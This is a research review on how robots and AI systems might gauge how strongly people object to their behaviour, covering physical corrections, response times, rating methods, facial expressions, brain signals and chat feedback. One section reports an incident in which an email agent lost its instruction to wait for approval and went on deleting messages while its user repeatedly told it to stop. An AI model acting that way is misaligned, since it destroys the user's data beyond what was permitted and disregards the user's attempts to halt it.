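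It is sensible to compare each person's response times only with their own. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people judged 60 pairs of short stories, and their median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. One of the quicker judges was a professional reader. A system that compared raw times across these people would mostly have measured how fast they read.

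### Why people move faster towards things they value

Neuroscientists call the speed of a movement its vigour, and usually compare it with other movements over the same distance. A theory associated with Reza Shadmehr and colleagues holds that people and animals choose movements that maximise:

(reward − effort) ÷ time

In a simplified version, a reach that lasts T seconds takes k ÷ T units of effort, so faster reaches are more tiring. The best duration is then 2k ÷ reward. If k is 1, the best reach lasts half a second for a reward of 4 and a quarter of a second for a reward of 8. Doubling k doubles the best duration.

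*Effort cost of harvest affects decisions and movement vigor of marmosets* tested the effect of effort. Marmosets earned food by looking at targets on a screen and collected it by licking a tube. When the researchers moved the tube farther from the marmosets' mouths, the animals worked longer before each meal, and their licks and eye movements slowed.

*Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* reports two experiments on human reaching, with 42 and 22 participants. People reached more vigorously as a reward became more likely. They also changed speed partway through a reach when they learned the outcome, in proportion to how much better or worse it was than expected. But their recent rewards affected their speed too, even when the current target was worth the same. Someone might therefore reach for a robot quickly partly because other things have recently gone well for them.

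According to the review *Vision as oculomotor reward*, monkeys also move their eyes sooner, faster and more accurately when they expect food, and people do much the same when they expect money. Gopal and Hikosaka (2025), in *Multiple groups of neurons in the superior colliculus convert value signals*, traced part of the mechanism in a monkey to three types of neuron in a brain area that controls eye movements. These neurons fired more for objects the animal had learned to associate with large rewards.

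The experiment closest to a person correcting a robot is probably the one in *Reward-Dependent Selection of Feedback Gains Impacts Rapid Motor Decisions*. People reached for a target while mechanical pushes knocked their arm off course. When the target was worth more, they reached faster, their muscles responded more strongly to the push, and their hand strayed less. People therefore seem to resist a disturbance more firmly when more is at stake, although in this experiment they were correcting their own movement rather than a robot's mistake.

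Value is only one influence on vigour. *Factorial variation of saccade vigor with dual decision processes* found that the speed of eye movements also depended on how efficiently people made the decisions behind them. It cites earlier work linking speed to confidence, urgency, effort and the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Decision speed and movement speed are therefore not independent, and a robot that counted a quick decision and a quick movement as separate evidence of disapproval would be overconfident.

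### Whether these findings apply to corrections

No study appears to have tested whether people decide or move faster when they object more strongly to what a robot is doing. The data to start looking may already exist, since Wang and colleagues calculated the initial velocity of people's hands as they corrected a robot arm, though they used it to infer where the arm should go. In theory, their study comes closer to the drift-diffusion model, because the steady-decline hypothesis draws on the idea that people keep track of a robot's deviations and step in once these have accumulated. But the study doesn't use decision speed to estimate how strongly people objected.

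Decision times probably would not carry over directly to interventions on a robot. In a choice experiment, timing starts when the question appears, but a robot's mistake has no clear beginning, and the person has to notice it before responding. People in Pang and colleagues' experiment typically took 2 to 4 seconds to respond to an error, whereas doubling the drift from 1 to 2 in the table shortens the decision by less than a second. A glance at a phone could hide a difference of that size. The evidence also changes as the robot moves, so a slow response may only mean that the mistake developed slowly. If the person never steps in, there is no response time to measure.

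A deadline can make someone respond quickly even when their disapproval is mild. A person who sees a mug about to spill can't wait for more evidence, which corresponds to a lower barrier in the model. With a drift of 1, lowering the barrier from 2 to 1 cuts the average time from 1.93 seconds to 0.76, which is faster than an unhurried person with twice the drift. Habit could have a similar effect, since someone correcting the same minor fault for the tenth time may hardly need to decide at all.

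A deadline also determines how fast the hand has to move. If the mug is 30 centimetres away and will spill in half a second, the person's hand has to average at least 60 centimetres a second to reach it in time, whether the coffee would land on a laptop or a tray. With two seconds left, 15 centimetres a second is enough. Caring more can even make someone slower, because a full mug over a laptop has to be handled carefully.

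It is also unclear what counts as the reward in a correction, because most research on vigour concerns movement towards something good, whereas a correction usually prevents something bad. The reaching experiments suggest that people might slow down if a robot's mistake acts as an unpleasant surprise, but they should speed up if the reward is the relief of stopping the robot. The test with cheap and expensive objects, which would show whether timing reflects the stakes, could also settle this if a sensor under the person's hand measured decision time separately from movement time.

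Until someone tests this, decision times are most promising where a system stops and asks whether it may go ahead. The question then has a clear start and two possible answers, which is the situation the drift-diffusion model describes. A refusal after half a second would be some evidence of a stronger objection than one after five seconds, as long as the same person gave both answers, the questions were of similar length, and the person was looking at the screen each time.

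## What repeated and prolonged corrections show

Suppose a robot carries a mug too high, and the person beside it pushes the arm down three times before the mug reaches the table. The person may mind the height a great deal. They may also have pushed again because the first push changed nothing, as happens under impedance control. Or the three pushes may be parts of one correction, in which the first lowered the arm but tipped the mug, and the other two straightened it.

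Treating corrections as messages has some support. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites evidence that when people rate a learning system's behaviour, they strongly tend to use the ratings to communicate with it rather than to reward or punish it. A system that adds up their feedback as a score may therefore misread it.

### One long push counted as twenty

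A robot can also count a single push as many corrections. Losey and colleagues assume that pushes are conditionally independent, so once the person's weights are fixed, one push gives no information about the next. This allows the robot to multiply the probabilities of all the pushes together, which it does at every time step. If it reads its sensors ten times a second, a two-second push counts as twenty corrections.

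Suppose a system measures a two-second push 10 times a second, and each reading is 1.2 times as likely to come from someone who objects strongly as from someone who objects mildly. Starting from even odds, one reading raises the probability of a strong objection to 55%. If the system treats all 20 readings as independent, they multiply the odds by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and raise the probability to 97%. At 60 readings a second, the same push would multiply the odds by about 3 billion, even though the person did nothing different.

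Readings a tenth of a second apart are not independent, because a hand that is pressing now will almost certainly still be pressing a moment later. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of readings:

effective readings = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of readings and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If n is 20 and ρ is 0.9, the push gives about as much evidence as 1.1 independent readings, and the probability of a strong objection returns to 55%.

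A cruder solution is to treat everything between first touch and release as one correction. This discards the duration of the push, but duration seems to be a poor guide to disapproval. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, people spent about as long correcting error-free runs as faulty ones.

Losey and colleagues' system replans after each update, which should move the planned path closer to what the person wants and allow them to let go sooner. But someone who holds the arm down for two seconds still triggers more updates than someone who moves it just as far and lets go after one second. Using the final weight to measure conviction would therefore partly measure how long the person held on.

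### Reading a sequence jointly

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that corrections are independent of each other. In its main example, two robot arms carry a full bag of groceries towards a wet part of a table. The person wants the bag somewhere else and doesn't want the arms to squeeze or stretch it, but can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm in the right direction distorts the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone will conclude that the person doesn't care about the bag's shape.

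Their method starts by turning the pushes into a series of paths. The first push bends the robot's original path, and each later push bends the path that the previous one produced. The robot then scores the whole series under each set of weights θ that it considers possible:

D = Σ w^(K−i) R(ξᵢ, θ) − γ Σ ‖aᵢ‖²

K is the number of corrections, aᵢ is the i-th push, and R(ξᵢ, θ) is the reward of the path after that push. The number w makes older corrections count for less, and γ sets how heavily effort counts. Including the intermediate paths reflects the assumption that people won't crush the groceries just to finish correcting sooner.

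Next, the robot compares this score with the best one that a person with those weights could have achieved in K corrections:

P(corrections | θ) ≈ exp(D) ÷ exp(best possible D)

Finding the best possible score is slow because the computer has to choose both when and how to push, so it does this in advance for a selection of weights. It tries random timings and optimises the pushes for each timing. While the person is correcting the robot, the robot only has to calculate D. It then multiplies the result by the prior probability of each set of weights and replans.

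This comparison accounts for the effort that Bajcsy and colleagues' update leaves out, because the best possible score depends on how much a person with particular aims would have needed to push. Weights that make some of the pushes unnecessary therefore become less likely.

Suppose getting the bag to the right place is worth 3, each push subtracts 1 for effort, and w is 1. A distorted bag subtracts 2 for a careful person and nothing for a careless one. The person pushes one arm, which moves the bag to the right place but squeezes it, and then pushes the other arm to restore its shape.

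- If the person is careful, the two paths score 1 and 3, and subtracting 2 for effort leaves 2. They could not have done better with one arm at a time, so the formula gives exp(0), or 1.
- If the person is careless, the paths score 3 and 3, which leaves 4 after effort. They could have scored 5 by skipping the second push, so the formula gives exp(−1), or 0.37.

The probability that the person is careful starts at 50% and stays there after the first push, because that push was as good a first move as either a careful or a careless person could have made. After the second push, it rises to 73%. A robot that judged each push separately, by how much the push improved the path minus the effort it took, would have been 88% sure after the first push that the person was careless. The second push would only have brought that probability back to 50%.

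Li and colleagues first tested the method with 15 people, who used the arrow keys in a web browser to correct either one simulated robot or a team of two. Joint interpretation identified the intended objective most accurately in both cases. A method that used only the final path did about as well with one robot, because people could fix nearly everything, but much worse with two.

Nine people then corrected a pair of real Franka Emika arms carrying a grocery bag, five times each. The robots had to identify the right objective out of three. Joint interpretation succeeded in 82% of attempts, the final path alone in 53%, and independent interpretation in 31%, about the same as guessing. With independent interpretation, the right objective sometimes started ahead but fell behind as more corrections came in.

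The difference is large, but the task suited the method, because no single push could show what the person wanted. The researchers also chose the objective themselves and asked participants to use as little effort as possible. With one arm and one fault, the method would probably help less. The study measured only whether the robots identified the objective, so it shows that interpreting pushes together can prevent a misreading. It did not test whether doing so can measure how strongly someone disapproves.

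The designer still has to decide where one correction ends and the next begins. If the system records a two-second push as twenty corrections, the differences between possible weights can build up. The discount limits this somewhat. With w at 0.8, the rewards of the twenty paths have a combined weight of 4.9 instead of 20.

### Whether the robot changed after the first correction

A second correction is more informative if the robot has already responded to the first. The table uses assumed probabilities for a mild and a strong objector and starts with even odds between them.

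| After the first correction, the robot | Mild objector corrects again | Strong objector corrects again | Probability of a strong objection after a second correction | Probability of a strong objection if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the same error | 0.90 | 0.95 | 51% | 33% |
| Has changed its behaviour | 0.30 | 0.80 | 73% | 22% |

If the robot repeats the error, almost anyone who corrected it once will do so again. A strong objector is only 1.06 times as likely as a mild one to make the second correction, so it is very weak evidence of how much the person minds. If the robot has instead lowered the mug most of the way, a mild objector will often accept the result, and a strong objector is then 2.7 times as likely as a mild one to correct it again.

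A system that confuses the two situations quickly becomes overconfident. Suppose the robot never changes and the person corrects it three more times. Multiplying the odds by 1.06 each time raises the probability of a strong objection to only 54%. If the system wrongly assumed it had improved each time, it would multiply the odds by 2.7 and reach 95%. A system therefore needs to record what it did after each correction as well as count the corrections.

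How much a second correction reveals also depends on whether the person can see that the robot has changed its plan. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. Someone who can't tell that the robot has updated may push again just to make sure. In the table, that would raise the mild objector's probability of pushing again from 0.30 towards 0.90 and make the second correction less informative. The review finds that showing people what the robot has learned can improve their teaching. This feedback should also make repeated corrections easier to interpret.

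### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta, gave an AI agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its earlier conversation to save space. During compaction, the agent lost her instruction.

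Willison (2026) quotes Yue's post about the incident and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old email. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, a column for *Fortune*, also quotes her as saying that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

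Yue clearly objected strongly, but the number of messages she sent is weak evidence of that, because someone with a much milder objection would also have written again when they saw the deletions continue. Running to the computer is better evidence because it took more effort, although by then she had no easier way to stop the agent.

The software's design may also have contributed to the repeats. In version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) expanded the list of phrases that stop the agent to include "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", which match two of Yue's three messages. This suggests that the earlier version had treated those two messages as ordinary ones.

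According to *Command queue*, part of OpenClaw's later documentation, when someone sends messages while the agent is working, OpenClaw normally holds them until the current round of actions finishes, then delivers them to the model together. If the software worked this way in February, several of Yue's messages could have reached the model at once. A model might mistake such messages for repeated objections to its behaviour when the person was only waiting for the first one to take effect.

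### Why corrections become less frequent

Suppose someone corrects a robot ten times in the first hour and four times in the third. The robot may have improved from 20 errors an hour to 8, while the person kept correcting half of them. Or it may still be making 20 errors an hour while the person, now tired, corrects only a fifth of them.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, advise designers to plan for fatigue because it is common. The studies they review found that people tend to give less feedback over time, particularly positive feedback. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz in which people advising a system for a long period became frustrated and bored when it bombarded them with questions. Asking people too often how much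 they mind could therefore make their later feedback less informative.

People's attention also varies for reasons unrelated to the system's performance. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that constant attention is burdensome for human teachers, and models some who advise mainly at the start, some at regular intervals and some mainly near the end. A system that assumed steady attention could mistake silence for approval when a teacher who advised mainly at the start later says nothing.

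Silence sometimes means approval. According to *Human AI interaction loop training* (2020), people have limited patience and mostly stop sending positive feedback while a system is acting correctly. But the evidence is mixed. One study that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi review found that people gave more praise when they noticed the system improving, while another found that they gradually gave less as it adopted what they had taught it. Most of this research concerns ratings and advice, so it may not apply directly to someone pushing a robot arm.

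People may also give up on correcting a system. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that people become less willing to interact with a system when its errors are severe, such as damaging property or hurting someone, and that this affects how much feedback they give. People could then correct the worst behaviour less often than moderately bad behaviour.

The noisily rational model can represent giving up if the value of a correction depends on whether the person expects it to work. Suppose the value gap is 3, the effort of correcting is 1 and β is 1. Someone who is sure a correction will work expects to gain 3 − 1 = 2, and corrects 88% of the time. After several failures, they may think a correction has a 20% chance of working. They then expect to gain 0.2 × 3 − 1 = −0.4, and the probability that they correct falls to 40%, although they object as strongly as before.

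A break could help tell these explanations apart, because a tired person should start correcting again afterwards, while a satisfied one has no reason to. Someone who has given up may start again only after seeing a correction work. The robot can also check whether the mug still travels at the height the person used to correct. If it does, an improvement can't be why they stopped correcting it, though they may have got used to the height.

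## Graded ratings, facial expressions, voice and brain signals

A system can ask people to rate how much they mind its behavior, instead of inferring this from how they intervene. It can also detect implicit feedback, which consists of reactions people didn't intend as ratings, such as a frown or the brain's response to a mistake. Both ratings and implicit feedback depend on what the person expected the system to do, as well as on how much they mind.

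### Why the same action earns weaker praise over time

In TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a trainer gives a learner numerical ratings while it works. The learner fits a model of the ratings and then takes whichever action it predicts will earn the highest one. As *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains, it fits the model by making the squared errors as small as possible:

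total error = Σ (h − Ĥ(s, a))²

Here h is the rating the trainer gave, and Ĥ(s, a) is the rating the model predicts for action a in situation s. If the trainer rates the same action in the same situation several times, the best prediction is the average. This assumes that a rating depends only on the quality of the action, not on how well the learner has been doing lately.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. Participants rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. In the first two rounds, the dog either walked straight through the green squares, took a needlessly long route around them, or took the best route. In the third round,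 every dog took the long route.

People praised or punished the same first step of that round depending on what the dog had done earlier. The step's average rating was 9.8 if the dog had previously walked through the green squares, −18.3 if it had taken the long route, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH, treats a rating as an advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

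A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the value of taking action a and then behaving as usual, and V is the value of behaving as usual from the start. For example, a robot can carry a mug level, worth 10 to the trainer, or tilted, worth 0. If it keeps the mug level 20% of the time, its usual behaviour is worth 2, so carrying the mug level earns a rating of Q − V = 10 − 2 = 8.

| How often the robot keeps the mug level | Value of its usual behaviour | Rating for a level mug | Rating for a tilted mug |
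|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | +8 | −2 |
| 50% | 5 | +5 | −5 |
| 90% | 9 | +1 | −9 |

As the robot improves, the trainer praises a level mug less and rates a tilted mug more harshly, even though the difference in value between the two stays at 10. A system that took the ratings literally would conclude that the trainer now minds tilting more than four times as much as before.

In this example the robot could correct for the change, because the rating for a tilted mug is always −10 multiplied by how often the robot keeps it level. Dividing −9 by 0.9 gives −10, and so does dividing −2 by 0.2. But the rating depends on how often the trainer *thinks* the robot keeps the mug level, which they can only estimate by watching.

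The results with the virtual dog don't fit the advantage formula exactly. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of 0, yet people rated it −18.3. Perhaps they were also comparing it with the best route, or had lost patience with a dog taking the same detour for the third time. The difference between that rating and the −10.8 for a dog that had got worse was not statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that ratings depend on past behaviour, but it doesn't provide a formula for removing the effect.

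### What the two methods do with a rating

COACH uses each rating to change the learner's behaviour directly:

change in settings = α × f × ∇π(a) ÷ π(a)

The settings are the numbers that control the robot's choices, f is the rating, and π(a) is the probability of the action. The gradient ∇π(a) is the change in settings that would raise this probability fastest, and α is the learning rate. Any positive rating makes the action more likely, and a bigger rating has a bigger effect.

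With TAMER, praising a behavior can make a robot stop doing it. MacGlashan and colleagues taught a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was much smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the model's predicted reward for staying still below that for moving.

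COACH learned all five behaviours tested on this robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. One of the researchers did all the training, so this is weak evidence of how well the methods would work with ordinary users. The controller had buttons for +1, +4 and −1 but none for −4, so the trainer could express stronger disapproval only by pressing −1 again.

People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after an event. This robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made 6 to 24 more decisions by the time the trainer pressed a button. TAMER spreads each rating over the decisions in that window. COACH assumes a fixed delay, about 0.2 seconds in this experiment, and also gives some of the credit or blame to earlier actions.

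Later researchers extended both methods to neural networks that can learn from images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) did this for COACH. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) tested a variant of COACH in a simulated grid. The variant learned well whether the ratings represented rewards, advantages or judgements of the learner's policy, but TAMER did badly when the ratings were plain rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the main theoretical lesson of this research is that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. A rating of −9 therefore has no fixed meaning as a measure of disapproval, even from the same person.

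### Sliders for comparing two behaviours

One way to reduce the influence of past behaviour is to show people two options and ask how much they prefer one to the other. Researchers also collect preference-strength labels like this for language models. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, had people compare videos of a robot serving a drink. The slider ran from −1, a strong preference for one path, to 1, a strong preference for the other. Their model of a person who makes no mistakes is:

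slider position = (reward of P − reward of Q) ÷ (α × δ)

P and Q are the two paths, and δ is the largest difference in reward between any two paths the robot could take. The number α sets how large a difference must be before the person pushes the slider all the way to the end. Any difference of α × δ or more gets that same answer. If δ is 10 and P's reward is 4 higher than Q's, someone with an α of 1 puts the slider at 0.4, and someone with an α of 0.5 puts it at 0.8. Someone with an α of 0.25 pushes it all the way to the end, so the robot learns only that the difference is at least 2.5.

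The slider therefore measures a preference relative to the person's own scale. If someone came to care ten times as much about everything, both the difference in reward and δ would grow tenfold, and their answers would stay the same. The slider can show whether a person minds a tilted mug more than a slow one, but not whether they mind a tilted mug more than somebody else does.

In two online studies, with 18 and 14 participants, each person answered ten questions with a slider and ten by choosing "A", "B" or "about equal". The reward functions that the robot learned from the slider answers predicted people's later answers significantly better than those it learned from the choices. The main test used further slider answers, which may have favoured the slider. Participants rated the two methods about the same when they watched the path that the robot had calculated was best for them.

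Participants found the slider slightly harder to use than the choices and no more expressive. Their answers were also noisy. After pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise at 0.35, which is large on a scale from −1 to 1. At that level, someone whose true answer is 0.3 would put the slider on the wrong side of the middle about one time in five. Sliders also require people to stop and compare two videos, so people can't use them to react to something as it happens, such as a mug tipping over.

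### Reading faces

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to learn from reactions people were having anyway. They point out that people scowl at robot vacuum cleaners and scold automatic doors without meaning to teach them anything.

The system first needs examples of faces paired with the value of what the person saw. The researchers filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi, which earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. They paid participants in proportion to the taxi's earnings so that they would want it to do well. Participants knew the camera was recording their reactions for research, but nobody asked them to teach the taxi or to make facial expressions at it.

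Software then measured their facial muscle and head movements. A neural network learned to estimate the probabilities of +6, −1 and −5 from a few moments of these measurements, including some from after the event. It received no information about what the taxi was doing, so in principle it could work on other tasks.

To learn a new person's preferences, the system considers every possible ranking of the three objects. For each ranking, it calculates a probability for how well the person's reaction fits each event they saw, and it multiplies these probabilities together as the episode goes on. The taxi then acts on the most probable ranking.

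The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024) on episodes it had not seen from the same 17 people. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi earned more than a randomly moving one in nine sessions. In seven, the system ended up giving the highest probability to rankings that lead to the best behaviour. The network also scored clips of a real robot sorting rubbish. When the researchers averaged these scores across 14 of the original participants, the resulting order of eight clips had a Kendall's τ correlation of 0.70 with the correct order (p = 0.034), where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random guesses.

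The taxi experiment is one of the few here in which the researchers knew how bad each mistake was for the person, since hitting a parked car cost five times as much as hitting a roadblock. The published scores don't show whether faces revealed that difference. Ranking the passenger, the roadblock and the parked car involves three pairs, two of which compare the passenger with something bad. A system that could tell good from bad but guessed between the two crashes would average a τ of (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3, or 0.67. Six of the researchers tried the task themselves, looking at the faces without knowing what the objects were. They averaged 0.21 and the best scored 0.57, both below the 0.67 possible without grading the crashes. For the sorting robot, the researchers dropped the separate categories and used only a score for how positive each reaction looked.

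This is evidence that faces can show whether something good or bad has happened, at least when people are paying full attention and have money at stake, but not that faces show how bad it was.

### What a face is reacting to

Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. People may also react late or before anything has happened, and some expressions last less than half a second. Outside a laboratory, a person may be frowning at something unrelated, such as their phone. The participants in this study sat in an isolated room with nothing else to look at, but even they could have been reacting to losing money rather than to the taxi's driving.

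People also differ greatly in how much they show. Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016), in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, asked 11 people to teach a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey. The robot deliberately got one sequence wrong. While it danced, two observers counted an average of 32 smiles, frowns, head movements and similar reactions per person. The most expressive participant produced 77.5, while three showed almost nothing, even when they had noticed a mistake. A system that used the same scale for everyone would treat those three as content.

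The researchers could not reliably tell when participants had noticed a mistake, because some reacted late and others ignored it, either because they were confused or because they wanted to get on with the lesson. They therefore labelled every reaction during a whole sequence as a response to the mistake. *Should robots display what they hear?* warns that people may find a robot's behaviour entirely appropriate when researchers have classed it as an error. In that case, a blank face may simply mean that the person doesn't object.

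### Tone of voice

Cui and colleagues also count tone of voice as implicit feedback, but their system used only faces and head movements. Voice has a practical advantage over facial expressions because people often name what they are talking about. When someone says "Not the laptop!", a robot can learn what they object to, and their tone might suggest how much it matters.

Loudness, like force, would be a poor measure of disapproval by itself. People raise their voices to be heard across a room or over a noisy motor, and the microphone picks up a louder sound when they stand closer. Urgency can also sharpen a voice, just as it can make a push harder. Researchers could test tone in the same way as timing, by comparing how people respond to minor and serious mistakes that happen at the same distance and with the same amount of warning.

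### The brain's response to a mistake

When people notice an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up an error-related potential, a brief, involuntary change in voltage. After a person's own mistake, the voltage dips at around 80 milliseconds and then rises by a larger amount between about 200 and 500 milliseconds. Researchers associate the rise with awareness of the error. Similar responses occur when people watch another person or a machine make a mistake.

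Detecting these responses is difficult. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 studies of people working with robots, in which average detection accuracies ranged from 54% to 87.2%. The lowest figure came from a test with only two participants. All the studies took place in laboratories, and in most of them the robot made mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials.

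If a robot rarely makes mistakes, a much larger share of an error detector's alarms would be false. For example, a detector that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct actions would be right in 63% of its alarms if 30% of the robot's actions were errors, but in only 17% if 5% were.

### Whether a bigger response means a worse mistake

Spüler and Niethammer (2015), in *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback*, tested whether brain signals show how large an error is. Ten people steered a cursor around falling blocks, and every few seconds the cursor veered off by 45, 90 or 180 degrees for two seconds. A computer could distinguish these errors from normal play with an accuracy of about 65%, and it recognised collisions with a block about 75% of the time. Its accuracy in telling one size of deviation from another was 47% to 50.5%, no better than chance.

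More recent results are mixed. Albrecht and Bellebaum (2023), in *Slip or fallacy?*, recorded 21 pianists playing difficult pieces. The early dip was larger when they missed the right key by two notes than when they missed it by one. But when other pianists watched videos of these performances, the size of the error made no significant difference (−1.35 microvolts for large errors and −1.19 for small ones, against −0.44 for correct notes). The observers missed many of the errors, and their brains may have been responding to surprise, the researchers suggest. Someone supervising a robot is usually an observer too, though a person steering it or holding its arm may be more like a player.

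*Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors* (Liu, Iwane and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a graded brain response. Its 32 participants moved a cursor with a joystick while the computer sometimes rotated the cursor's path by 3, 6, 9 or 12 degrees. The later rise in brain voltage was larger when the rotation was larger, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.69 in the two training groups.

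But larger rotations are also easier to notice. In one group, people noticed 37% of the 3-degree rotations and 79% of the 6-degree ones. At 6 degrees, the response averaged 1.46 microvolts when they noticed the rotation and 0.43 when they missed it, although the rotation was the same size. Noticing doesn't explain the whole effect of size, since the response to 3-degree rotations that people noticed was only 0.47. But people may have been less sure of what they had seen at 3 degrees, and earlier research links this part of the signal to the strength of a person's evidence of an error.

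This could also help explain why Spüler and Niethammer found no effect. Even their smallest deviation, 45 degrees, is hard to miss, so people may have been equally sure about all three deviations. A simpler explanation is that Liu and colleagues averaged thousands of trials, while Spüler and Niethammer's computer had to classify each error from a single recording, as a robot would.

In these experiments, "severity" meant the size of the deviation rather than how much the person minded, since nobody lost anything important when the cursor veered off or the pianist hit a wrong note. But the review *Errare machinale est* cites studies in which the early dip varied with how important an error was to the task. The dip also varied with people's awareness of the error and between individuals. The robot's appearance may matter too. *Human in the collaborative loop* describes experiments in which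 a computer could detect from people's brain activity whether the robot they were watching was humanlike.

### Robots that learn from brain signals

A robot can still learn from these responses without knowing how severe an error was. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, used them as rewards while a robot learned what a person's gestures meant. In a simulated version of the task with seven people, they detected the responses with a balanced accuracy of 91%, a measure that gives errors and correct actions equal weight.

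Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021), in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, used brain signals to learn how much room people wanted a robot arm to leave around obstacles such as a wine glass. Their 13 participants let go of a joystick when they thought the arm was about to hit something. The system then gave each path a weight:

weight = 1 − probability of an error response

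Paths with a high weight influenced the reward function more, and the robot adapted to a person's preferences after fewer than five examples. The detector was 83% accurate when the researchers aligned the recordings with the release of the joystick, but only 70% accurate when it had to monitor the signal continuously. An ordinary intervention could therefore help a robot interpret brain signals by showing roughly when the person objected.

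Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, turned the same quantity into a reward at every step. A simulated arm had to pick up a can and carry it past several obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts when trained with the brain signals, 54% with a detailed hand-designed reward, and 0% with only a reward for success and penalties for collisions. The signals came from earlier recordings of 12 people watching a robot make mistakes, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm. Giving the brain signals more weight made the arm learn faster. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also reports that the benefit for a seven-joint arm depended on this weight.

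This reward varies smoothly between 0 and 1, but it reflects the detector's confidence that the person noticed an error, not how strongly they disapproved. Kim trained the detector on recordings labelled only "error" or "no error". If someone clearly notices a trivial mistake, the detector might give a probability of 95%, and the robot would receive a reward of 0.05. If a serious mistake produces a noisy recording, the probability might be 50% and the reward 0.5. The robot would then learn more strongly from the trivial mistake.

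The person's state of mind also affects the signal. In the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the signal was weaker when people had to do mental arithmetic at the same time, and it shrank in some participants who became bored during the second half of a long task. A robot that treated a weaker signal as a milder objection would tend to underestimate the seriousness of its mistakes when its supervisor was busy or had become bored late in a long task.

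## How chat assistants and coding agents read the strength of an objection

People can't physically correct a chat assistant, so they object by typing, clicking or pressing a key. Some of these actions provide clues similar to the force and timing of a physical correction, and those clues are just as ambiguous.

| What the person does | What it could measure | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
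| Interrupts the agent partway through | How bad the work looks so far | They already have what they need, or want to add a detail |
| Undoes the work | Whether they would rather have nothing than this | Undoing takes one click, so a mild objection is enough |
| Rewrites the answer | How much effort a better version is worth to them | They have their own style, or enjoy editing |
| Rephrases the request | How far the answer missed the point | The first request was unclear |
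| Repeats a complaint | Whether they still object after the system has responded | The first complaint had no effect, as when Yue tried to stop OpenClaw |
| Types in capitals or swears | How frustrated they are | Habit, or a bad morning |

Interrupting an agent usually takes one keypress, so it reveals as little about the size of the value gap as an effortless press of a robot's stop button. Capitals are almost as easy to type, but they have one advantage over force as a signal, because nothing about a chat assistant makes people type in capitals, whereas a stiff robot can make them push harder whatever they feel.

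### Finding complaints in ordinary conversations

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback that people give chat assistants without being asked. They defined one positive category (thanks and praise) and four negative ones: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something the answer left out. They took 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million, and removed the offensive and non-English ones. In the remaining 223, they found 101 pieces of feedback, nine of them positive, spread across 77 conversations.

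They then had a language model, Mixtral, search for feedback. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct (43% precision), and its recall was 58%. It often confused one kind of complaint with another but never confused complaints with praise. Across the whole collection, it extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback.

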